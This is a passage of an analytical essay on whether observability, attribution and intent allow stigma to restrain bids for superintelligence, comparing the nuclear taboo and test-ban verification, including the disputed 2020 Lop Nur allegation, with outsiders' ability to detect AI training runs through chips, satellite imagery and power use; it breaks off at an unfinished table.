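# Observability, attribution and intent as conditions for stigmatizing a violation, from nuclear weapons to AI training

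## Stigma, taboos and the claim that violations must be visible, attributable and intended

A norm is a shared expectation about what actors of a given kind ought or ought not to do. Some norms carry stigma, meaning that whoever breaks them suffers lasting social disgrace in addition to any material penalty, such as a fine, an embargo or a military reprisal. Scholars of international politics took up both ideas to explain why governments sometimes refrain from using a useful weapon even when nobody could have punished them for it. The standard example is nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since August 1945.

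Since 2025, scientists, politicians and the heads of some AI companies have called for restraint on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields. Whether stigma could enforce such restraint depends partly on what outsiders can find out. Stigma seems to need observability (others can learn that the act took place and that it was of the prohibited kind), attribution (others can establish who is responsible, in a way that third parties accept) and intent (the violator meant to do it, or knowingly accepted it). A government that drops a nuclear bomb on a city meets all three conditions, while a company that secretly trains a dangerous AI system, partly for profit and partly for its government, may meet none.

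### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), defines a norm as a standard of right or wrong for actors with a given identity. A taboo is an especially forceful prohibition that protects people from behaviour they regard as dangerous. At full strength, it keeps them from seriously considering the forbidden act. On her account, the nuclear taboo prohibits the first use of nuclear weapons in practice though not in law. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, not the record of non-use, since states could hold back for decades out of prudence without thinking first use shameful.

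She also describes the taboo as a "bright line" norm: once any state uses a nuclear weapon, everyone is immediately in a new world whose consequences nobody can foresee. Firing a small warhead at tanks in an empty desert would cross the line, just as destroying a capital would. But the taboo covers only use. States may test nuclear weapons, own them, threaten with them and train to fire them without breaking it, and Tannenwald's later book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, expressly excludes testing from its definition of "use". This makes the comparison with AI awkward, because a norm against superintelligence would forbid making it. The closest nuclear parallel is therefore the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts who may acquire the weapons and which several states stayed outside or left.

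In 1945 the atomic bomb carried no particular stigma. In a survey shortly after the war, about 86 percent of Americans approved of its use, and the air force planned to drop it on enemy cities again. As late as 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the whole world to accept nuclear use once other countries had the weapons. Tannenwald traces the later stigma to several simultaneous pressures. President Truman gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission and reserved the decision to use them for the president, which set them apart from artillery. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a separate category. Tannenwald regards this kind of sorting as a first step in stigmatizing anything, because people have to see a thing as different from similar things before they can find it abhorrent. A grassroots movement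 accounted for much of the remaining change, with some help from Soviet propaganda and despite steady resistance from Washington. By 1994 American approval of the 1945 bombings had fallen to slightly more than half.

The bombing of Hiroshima met all three conditions. Truman announced it and threatened Japan with "a rain of ruin from the air", so it was clear what had happened, who had done it and that they had meant to. Little disgrace followed in the United States, because there was not yet a norm against using nuclear weapons. Observability, attribution and intent therefore can't be sufficient for stigma, though they may still be necessary.

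But Americans knew much less about the radiation than about the blast. The War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, made a sustained effort to minimize evidence of radiation sickness. Tannenwald thinks they did this because they were uneasy about a comparison with poison gas, which President Roosevelt had publicly denounced. If she is right, officials saw within months that their reputation depended on what kind of act the public took the bombing to be.

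### Why a nuclear attack is hard to hide, disown or excuse

A nuclear attack kills in the open. Tannenwald calls a violation "a very public event" and contrasts it with the taboo on paedophilia, which offenders can break in secret many times over without weakening it. (She takes this publicity to be a danger as well: even one limited use might set a precedent, and the society of states is small and has few ways to contain the damage.)

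Few actors could be responsible for a nuclear attack. Tannenwald counted eight nuclear powers in 2005, and there are nine with North Korea. The warhead would also normally arrive by aircraft or missile, during a war whose sides everybody knows. Terrorists with a stolen weapon would be harder to identify, but stigma only works on actors who want the good opinion of the audience. Tannenwald doubts that the taboo would hold terrorists back, since they can gain attention by doing what others find abhorrent.

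A government that used a nuclear weapon would struggle to pass it off as an accident. In the United States only the president can order nuclear use, and any government claiming an accident would have to explain how a warhead was armed, launched and aimed at its enemy by mistake. Such mistakes are still possible. Tannenwald expects that the world could treat an inadvertent use, or a use by a so-called rogue state, as an aberration and might even strengthen the taboo in response, whereas a deliberate use by a major nuclear power would be "a hard case". She is asking whether the taboo would survive, not how much the violator would be blamed, so the passage supports the intent condition only indirectly.

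### Who wants restraint on superintelligence

Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a computation that uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single additions and multiplications. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A bid for superintelligence is an attempt to build it, especially to gain lasting dominance. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building such systems, points out that the only known way to make powerful and general AI is through massive computations, and that not doing something so difficult and expensive is, in a sense, easy.

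Demands for restraint vary widely in strength. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control and the public strongly supports it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study, the institute's polling found that 64 percent of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Others would prohibit it outright and soon. Andrea Miotti, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), asks governments not to wait for another warning shot. A guest commentary at RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls for the United Kingdom to ban development on its own soil and then build a coalition for a global ban. A draft treaty, *An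 International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), follows the form of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently.

The companies themselves have asked for something milder. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his main points: compulsory risk assessments, independent evaluators with access like an employee's, government power to block unsafe models, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successors. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain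 in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

The objection to all of these is that states will race whatever anyone signs. If either the United States or China stopped alone, it would fall behind the other. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence and investments of more than 53 billion dollars. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* disputes the objection, arguing that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

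### Sabotage and disgrace

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, took the racing objection seriously but drew a different conclusion from it. They argue that voluntary pauses by industry cannot end the race, since governments see AI as a way to military dominance. In March 2025 they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under their proposal, a state would expect its rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, with cyberattacks on its training runs or, at worst, attacks on its data centres, and so would not make one.

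Critics have asked whether the threat of sabotage would deter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites two replies, one by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on what the scheme would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence, and one by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr on stability. One difficulty is that a state can only sabotage a project it has noticed, and rivals' AI progress is hard to observe.

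Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on deterrence and involves no stigma. Deterrence works through fear of what others will do to the violator, while stigma works through what others will think of the violator and what the violator's own officials, voters and staff would think of themselves. Colleen Larkin and Stacie Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, contrast shame and guilt with fear and self-preservation, but they treat these as a spectrum because even a coldly calculating leader faces real consequences for acts that others consider illegitimate.

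That makes it hard to tell which mechanism kept the peace. Tannenwald has a good argument that fear alone did not. The United States refrained from nuclear use in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War, and Britain refrained in the Falklands, against enemies who could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. She claims that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, but not all of it. A sceptic can reply that we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, so the taboo may look stronger than it is because it has never faced enough pressure. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which had language models play out simulated nuclear crises, makes this point in passing.

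Sabotage and stigma both depend on information, but in different forms. A rival planning sabotage needs the information before the training run has finished, and it can act on secret intelligence that it never shares. Stigma depends on facts that many people accept. Ideally these facts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them and knows that the others know them, because a government that joins in condemning a violator wants some assurance that it will not be alone. Stigma can come later than sabotage and still punish the violator. But if it comes after someone has built superintelligence, the punishment may no longer matter, so most of its value would come from developers expecting it beforehand.

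### The argument from opacity

The case for doubting that disgrace could restrain AI developers runs as follows.

1. An audience imposes stigma, so the audience must learn of the act.
2. Stigma must fall on someone, so the audience must know who that is.
3. Audiences blame intended violations more than accidents.
4. AI development is opaque, many hands produce each system, and the same system serves both civilian and military purposes.
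5. So a norm against bids for superintelligence will carry little stigma unless transparency supplies what is missing.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, except that stigma depends on what audiences believe. A false accusation can disgrace a government, and a true one does it no harm if nobody believes it. Premise 2 looks just as safe, but it doesn't specify whether "someone" means a person, a company, a state or an industry. Under premise 3, intent affects only the degree of stigma, so that premise cannot support a conclusion stronger than the stated one of "little" stigma.

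The argument depends mostly on premise 4, and the companies' own proposals provide some evidence for it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as part of a common measure, and published its own models' values. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that those values come from internal code, that third parties cannot verify them, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that they are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI also said it had paused training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. So even a frontier developer, with its technical advantages over the public, could not see what its competitors were doing. OpenAI also mixes purposes openly, describing its work through commercial, national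 and human "lenses" in a single paragraph.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone because, as Hiroshima already showed, stigma also requires an audience that believes the act is wrong. Alibaba announced its roadmap publicly, under its own name and as a deliberate plan, and the announcement brought talk of investment and no evident disgrace. The plan was already transparent, but the audience Alibaba cares about had no settled belief that trying to build superintelligence is wrong.

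## Observability: how nuclear explosions are detected, and when they are not

Before a government can be disgraced for breaking a norm, somebody has to detect that something happened, identify it by ruling out innocent events that look the same, and show others the evidence until the violation becomes common knowledge. Observability can fail at any of these steps. Another government's spies may detect an event without being able to identify it, or they may identify it but keep the evidence secret to protect their sources.

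When a nuclear bomb falls on a city in wartime, all of this takes a few hours. Testing is more useful for studying observability, because governments can test in secret and sometimes have reasons to. The norm against testing is also weaker than the taboo on use. The nuclear powers tested routinely for decades. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government, counts 1,054 American tests up to 1992 and 715 Soviet ones. Governments restricted testing in stages. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but mutual accusations of cheating kept that treaty out of force until 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it is still not in force. Of the 44 states that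 must ratify it, nine have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification. China and the United States are among the nine.

Most states observe the 1996 ban anyway. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since then, and SWP points out that newer nuclear powers test partly to send a signal, which only works if their adversaries notice. Tests are therefore hardest to detect when a government has promised not to test and wants others to believe it has kept that promise.

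### How seismologists find an underground test

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Seismologists compare the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes. When many stations have recorded a large event, they can usually identify and locate it. The waves from a small event fade into background noise before they reach most stations, so seismologists may have to work from a single recording.

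The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, runs a worldwide network of more than 300 stations to detect nuclear explosions. The network has seismometers, sensors for sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Radioactive traces would be the best evidence, since neither an earthquake nor a chemical explosion creates fission products. But if the rock seals in an underground explosion, there may be no traces to find.

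Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, says that the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. Stations also record smaller tremors, but the organisation expects to detect tests reliably only from that size. Seismologists can detect smaller explosions at old test sites by comparing new signals with recordings of past explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, who thought that such comparisons could reveal underground explosions of a few tonnes.

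A government can try to hide a nuclear test by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that absorbs much of the shock. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, the best result on record came in a salt dome and cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor would be 20 to 40. The report also warned that uncertainty about the amount of muffling would make decoupling technically difficult. The government can't be sure beforehand how much of the explosion foreign seismologists will detect.

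### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and every visit that reduced American doubt also gave foreigners a chance to spy.

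The gap between three and seven looks trivial, but a simple model suggests otherwise. Suppose that fifty ambiguous tremors occur in a year, that inspectors choose which to investigate at random, and that a visit always settles the matter. If only one of the fifty is a test, three inspections have a 6 percent chance of finding it and seven have a 14 percent chance, so a single test would probably escape either way. If ten of them are tests, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 50 percent with three inspections and 81 percent with seven. The extra visits matter much more against a testing programme than against a single test. (Real inspectors would do better than chance, since they would start with the most suspicious tremors.)

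The two sides never closed the gap, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year prohibited the tests that other countries had the best chance of detecting from outside. It left out underground tests, the one category that would have needed inspectors on the ground. Both superpowers went on testing underground without breaking the treaty. After agreeing the 1974 limit, each conducted about 300 more underground tests before that limit came into force.

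### The Lop Nur allegation

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. The US had voiced suspicions since 2019, but Liang describes this as its first direct accusation that China had violated its test-ban obligations. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from around Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

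The CTBTO's reply changed between the two American statements. On 6 February Floyd said that the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test, and that later analysis had not altered this. On 17 February he said that it had detected two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the first statement left these events out. Floyd's statements are compatible, since a tremor too small to classify does not have the characteristics of a test. But anyone who read only the first would probably have concluded that the network had detected nothing that needed explaining.

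So the event was detected, but only barely, and experts disagreed about whether it was an explosion. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. It added that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, particularly when seismologists have data from only one high-quality station, and it would neither confirm nor refute the allegation. SWP went further in a report published in August, placing the source beneath the Lop Nur test site and arguing that two signals twelve seconds apart fit neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast. It suggested that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the explosion.

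The CTBTO's coordinates don't fit this account well. Osugi notes that they are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. They are also about 60 kilometres from each other, whereas a cavity should collapse where the explosion happened. But seismologists can't locate such weak events precisely from one station, so the coordinates don't refute SWP. SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive.

SWP's argument from the size of the explosion is partly circular. The State Department estimated a yield of 10 tonnes from the seismic data. SWP multiplies this by the decoupling factors for hard rock and gets 200 to 400 tonnes, more than the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments, and infers that a nuclear explosion probably took place. (The same factors applied to NORSAR's estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes give 60 to 600.) But the yield is only that large if somebody muffled the explosion, and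 the main reason to think so is the suspicion that it was a nuclear test. The second tremor is some independent evidence of muffling, if a collapsing cavity caused it. Without decoupling, about ten tonnes of ordinary explosive or a small earthquake could have produced the signal. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian test in 1997.

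*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, compared pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and found no significant change. This counts slightly against the allegation, but Lop Nur is large, and China could have tested elsewhere on the site or in the same tunnel without leaving marks on the surface.

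The United States has since tried to get better at detecting decoupled explosions. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives, together with radioactive tracers, in a tunnel at its Nevada test site. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the data will refine the models and algorithms that American analysts use. That should help them detect and identify explosions, but it will not help convince anyone else unless Washington also shares its methods and recordings. The Energy Department announced the experiment the same day, so foreign seismologists did not have to guess what it was. The 1996 treaty encourages similar announcements, and Osugi suggests that China could give notice of explosions above 300 tonnes of TNT to avoid suspicion.

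### Why the charge did not become common knowledge

Even a well-founded accusation can fail to convince other governments. The United States may have much better evidence than it has released, and SWP accepts that it has understandable reasons to protect its intelligence sources. But other governments then have to take the word of a country with an interest in the answer, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. China called the charge groundless and said that Washington was inventing a pretext. That interest doesn't show that the charge is false, since a government planning to test again would welcome true evidence as much as false, but it gives sceptical governments a reason to wait.

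SWP reports that China turned down the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada site and has not convincingly explained the 2020 event. The institute thinks this makes the accusation more credible. It is only modest evidence of guilt, because although an innocent government could have shown inspectors around, nuclear powers keep secrets at their test sites whether or not they are cheating.

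An impartial inspection might have settled the question. The 1996 treaty provides for consultations between states and for on-site inspections, in which a team would search for evidence near the source of the tremor. None of this can happen until the treaty enters into force, and neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified it. After six years, inspectors might also find less evidence. Osugi explains that the CTBTO supplies data, while the treaty's member states make the final judgement on what an event was.

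As a result, different audiences believe different things. PISM reported on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, treated the "covert June 2020 test" as an established fact and described which weapons programmes it had advanced.

### A line that instruments cannot see

Even if seismologists had proved that an explosion took place at Lop Nur, China might still deny having broken the norm, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions without defining them. The United States reads it as a "zero-yield" ban, under which an experiment may compress plutonium with chemical explosives but must not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. It has conducted 34 such "subcritical" experiments since 1992. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez, however, call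 zero yield more of a political distinction than a purely technical one, because it is hard to say exactly where scattered fission in a subcritical mass ends and a self-sustaining reaction begins.

Crossing Tannenwald's "bright line" around nuclear use is easy to observe. The zero-yield limit on nuclear tests is also a bright line in principle, but an outsider can't see whether an experiment crossed it. The same tunnel, warhead parts and chemical explosives could be used in a permitted experiment or a prohibited one, and scientists may even cross the line by accident, when a safety test produces an unplanned yield.

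Negotiators could have avoided some of this by banning only explosions large enough to detect. SWP explains that they set no minimum yield because they did not want to create loopholes. The negotiators of 1963 had faced the same choice and settled for a ban they could verify. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that if the United States insists on testing, it should seek an agreement that permits very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under transparent monitoring. Violations would then be easier to identify, but governments would also be declaring some nuclear tests acceptable, which Rodgers and Bermudez concede might slightly weaken the norm.

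### What an alarm is worth

An alarm from a good monitoring system can still be wrong more often than right. Suppose that, before looking at any data, observers think there is a 5 percent chance that a certain state secretly tested a weapon in a given year. Suppose also that monitors raise an alarm in 90 percent of the years with a test and in 10 percent of the years without one. These figures are invented, and nobody has established such rates for Lop Nur. In 1,000 such years, the state would test in 50 and the monitors would raise 45 correct alarms. In the other 950 they would raise 95 false ones. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 percent, would point to a real violation:

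(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.32

The alarm makes it more than six times as likely that the accused state is guilty, but the state is still more likely to be innocent, so its denial would probably be true.

The answer depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. Someone who put the chance of cheating at 30 percent would move to 79 percent after the same alarm, while someone who started at 1 percent would reach only 8 percent. They could agree about the instruments and the arithmetic and still disagree about whether to condemn. This may partly explain the disagreement over Lop Nur. SWP notes that China has conducted only 45 acknowledged tests and has strong incentives to gather more data as it modernises its arsenal. People who find this persuasive start with a higher estimate of the chance of cheating than people who remember past American intelligence errors.

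Better instruments would narrow the disagreement, but for a single alarm to take observers from 5 percent to 95 percent sure, the monitors could give false alarms in only about one quiet year in 400. A second alarm is more practical. If it is independent of the first and equally reliable, it raises the probability from 32 to 81 percent. Independence is hard to get, though, because an earthquake that resembles an explosion at one seismic station may resemble one at the next. Radioactive gas or an inspector's soil sample would give observers new information. Osugi notes that nobody has announced any radioactive traces from the 2020 event.

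Governments also have to decide how much evidence they need before condemning a state. If they condemned after every alarm, they would disgrace 95 innocent states for every 45 guilty ones, and a state that kept its promise would still face a 10 percent risk of disgrace each year. If they waited for two independent alarms, they would condemn 81 percent of violators and 1 percent of the innocent. Under either rule, cheating would raise a state's risk of disgrace by 80 percentage points, so waiting would deter cheating equally well and spare nearly all innocent states. If governments demanded certainty, they would condemn almost nobody, and secret testing would carry almost no stigma.

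A suspicion of 32 percent is still worth acting on. A government can ask for an explanation, install more sensors or adjust its own defences. A public accusation of cheating is harder to match to the strength of the evidence, and a wrong accuser loses credibility for the next case. Publicity may also harm the norm if it persuades other states that everyone is testing. SWP recommends that Germany take the allegation seriously, but for Germany and Europe it proposes transparency and confidence-building measures.

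If China did test, its decision to hide the test could be evidence that the norm has some hold on Beijing. DiNanno argued that China concealed its explosions because it knew that they violated its commitments. But China had other reasons for secrecy. SWP notes that the American moratorium allows the United States to test again if another state does, and experts largely agree that China would gain most from a general return to testing but might still prefer to gather data alone. China would therefore have hidden a test whether it feared an American response or disgrace.

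Washington soon moved the dispute into private talks. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a September *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had been "quietly holding talks" with China about its arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. According to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of the same report, American officials proposed radiation sensors and seismic instruments, which could supply the independent evidence that the 2020 case lacks. In October, Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that the administration was also pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Xi, Putin and Trump agreed a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). It repeated that a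 nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention testing.

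## What outsiders can see of an AI training run

A seismic station 720 kilometres away recorded the tremor near Lop Nur without needing China's permission. An AI training run produces no signal that travels so far. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does other work in a data centre, and it is hard to tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Without the developer's help, an observer has to infer what is happening from chip purchases, buildings, hiring, publications and released models.

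These signs are mostly evidence of what a developer could do, but a norm against bids for superintelligence concerns what the developer is doing and why.

### Who has the chips

Frontier developers train on specialised chips that very few factories can make. Analysts usually count these chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips that would match their peak speed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that the research institute Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that analysts could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then have at most roughly a million chips, but that is also enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

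An observer who knows who owns a data centre may still not know who is using it, because developers rent much of their compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them in foreign clouds. Training a model in a foreign cloud involves no chip purchases or new buildings at home that an observer could notice.

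National totals are also uncertain. One analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and cloud access, and put China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague's article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, instead estimated how many chips the country's chatbots, recommendation algorithms, surveillance and training would keep busy, and got 2.8 million. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate assumes that a fifth of all Chinese AI chips are running at any moment. At 10 percent, the low end of the article's range, the estimate becomes 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it becomes 1.9 million. The author concedes that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

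### Buildings and power

Large data centres are easier to find than chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers search satellite images for cooling equipment outside a building or on its roof, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers use. They think such an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

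Epoch AI has applied the method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, when colour distortions in the images indicated that its cooling fans were turning. In March 2026 water vapour above some of the towers suggested that they were still in use. By August three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch's cooling model gave 286 MW for the site's four densely cooled buildings, which Epoch checked against the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

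Nobody outside saw the chips, though, so Epoch inferred their type and number largely from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about chip numbers, chip types or power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that images cannot show what is indoors, but defends their use for tracking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. The Horinger case supports that defence more for estimates of power than for estimates of chips. Huawei had also announced the site, so the case doesn't test whether outsiders would find a data centre that its owner wanted to hide.

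Some large sites are hard to assess from outside even when nobody is hiding them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external cooling fans, but a single one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch sometimes can't tell who is using a site. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus of about 123,000 H100-equivalents and lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips.

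An electricity meter on the supply cable could reveal more. During training, chips alternate about once a second between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a detector for this pattern caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. But installing the meter normally requires cooperation that an outside observer lacks.

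### Staff, publications and released models

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images and open-source information only as supplements to stronger methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Intelligence work is the only main method they describe that a state could use alone, and they note that third parties find its results harder to verify. Hiring is a weaker signal. A company that recruits many specialists in very large computing clusters is probably planning a very large run, but its job advertisements will not reveal the algorithm, and it can move existing staff onto a secret project without advertising. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, two of which include monitoring researchers' employment.

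Publications reveal more about a developer's methods, but only those it chooses to describe. Outsiders can sometimes check what it says. For example, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines, among other things, whether the Chinese company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as it claims. The paper uses public disclosures, technical papers and supply-chain data.

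A released model is the best evidence of capability, since anyone with access can test it. But release comes after training has ended, possibly after a long gap in which only the developer uses the model. A bid for superintelligence might never reach release, because a model that is good at AI research could be worth more to its developer as a secret tool for building the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period for powerful new models concerns this gap, and satellite images could not show whether a company was complying with it. Restraint is equally hard to see, and the public learned of OpenAI's training pause because OpenAI announced it.

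### A run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose that a developer wants to spend 10^26 FLOP on one model and that each H100 does 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP of useful work per second. With 100,000 chips the run takes about a month:

10^26 / (100,000 × 3.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2.9 million seconds ≈ 33 days

The example assumes a conservative speed, less than a fifth of the H100's peak. Epoch AI puts that peak at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 8-bit number format that it believes most frontier runs use. A developer who sustained 40 percent of the peak would finish in 15 days, or could use only 44,000 chips and take the full 33 days.

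Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s in their servers. Epoch's method adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which makes 148 MW, and then 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other overheads at peak. The computers would therefore draw about 150 MW and the whole site 180 to 210 MW. At Epoch's average of 38 billion dollars per gigawatt of computing equipment, the site would cost more than 5 billion dollars to build. Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW. The computers for this run would need 85 MW at that efficiency and 210 MW at Horinger's.

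The developer might instead divide the run among ten sites of 10,000 chips, each needing about 15 MW for its computers. One such site alone would need eleven months. Dividing the run is harder to engineer, because the chips have to exchange results so often that distant sites need very fast links or a training method that communicates less. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. They rely on a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, and they warn that intelligence agencies may do better. At 15 MW, each of the ten sites would therefore be just large enough to find.

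If the run were split across ten sites, observers would probably still find some of them. Suppose they have a 60 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others. They would find six on average and miss all ten only about once in 10,000 attempts. But they would find all ten less than 1 percent of the time, and nothing visible from above would show that the sites they found were connected. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which they think is probably an undercount, and aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power continuously. Each of the ten sites would do only 10^25 FLOP in the 33 days, so any site that observers found could, on its own, be complying with a rule that banned runs of 10^26 FLOP.

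At still smaller scales the buildings themselves stop standing out:

| Work done in 33 days | H100 chips | Power for the computers | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
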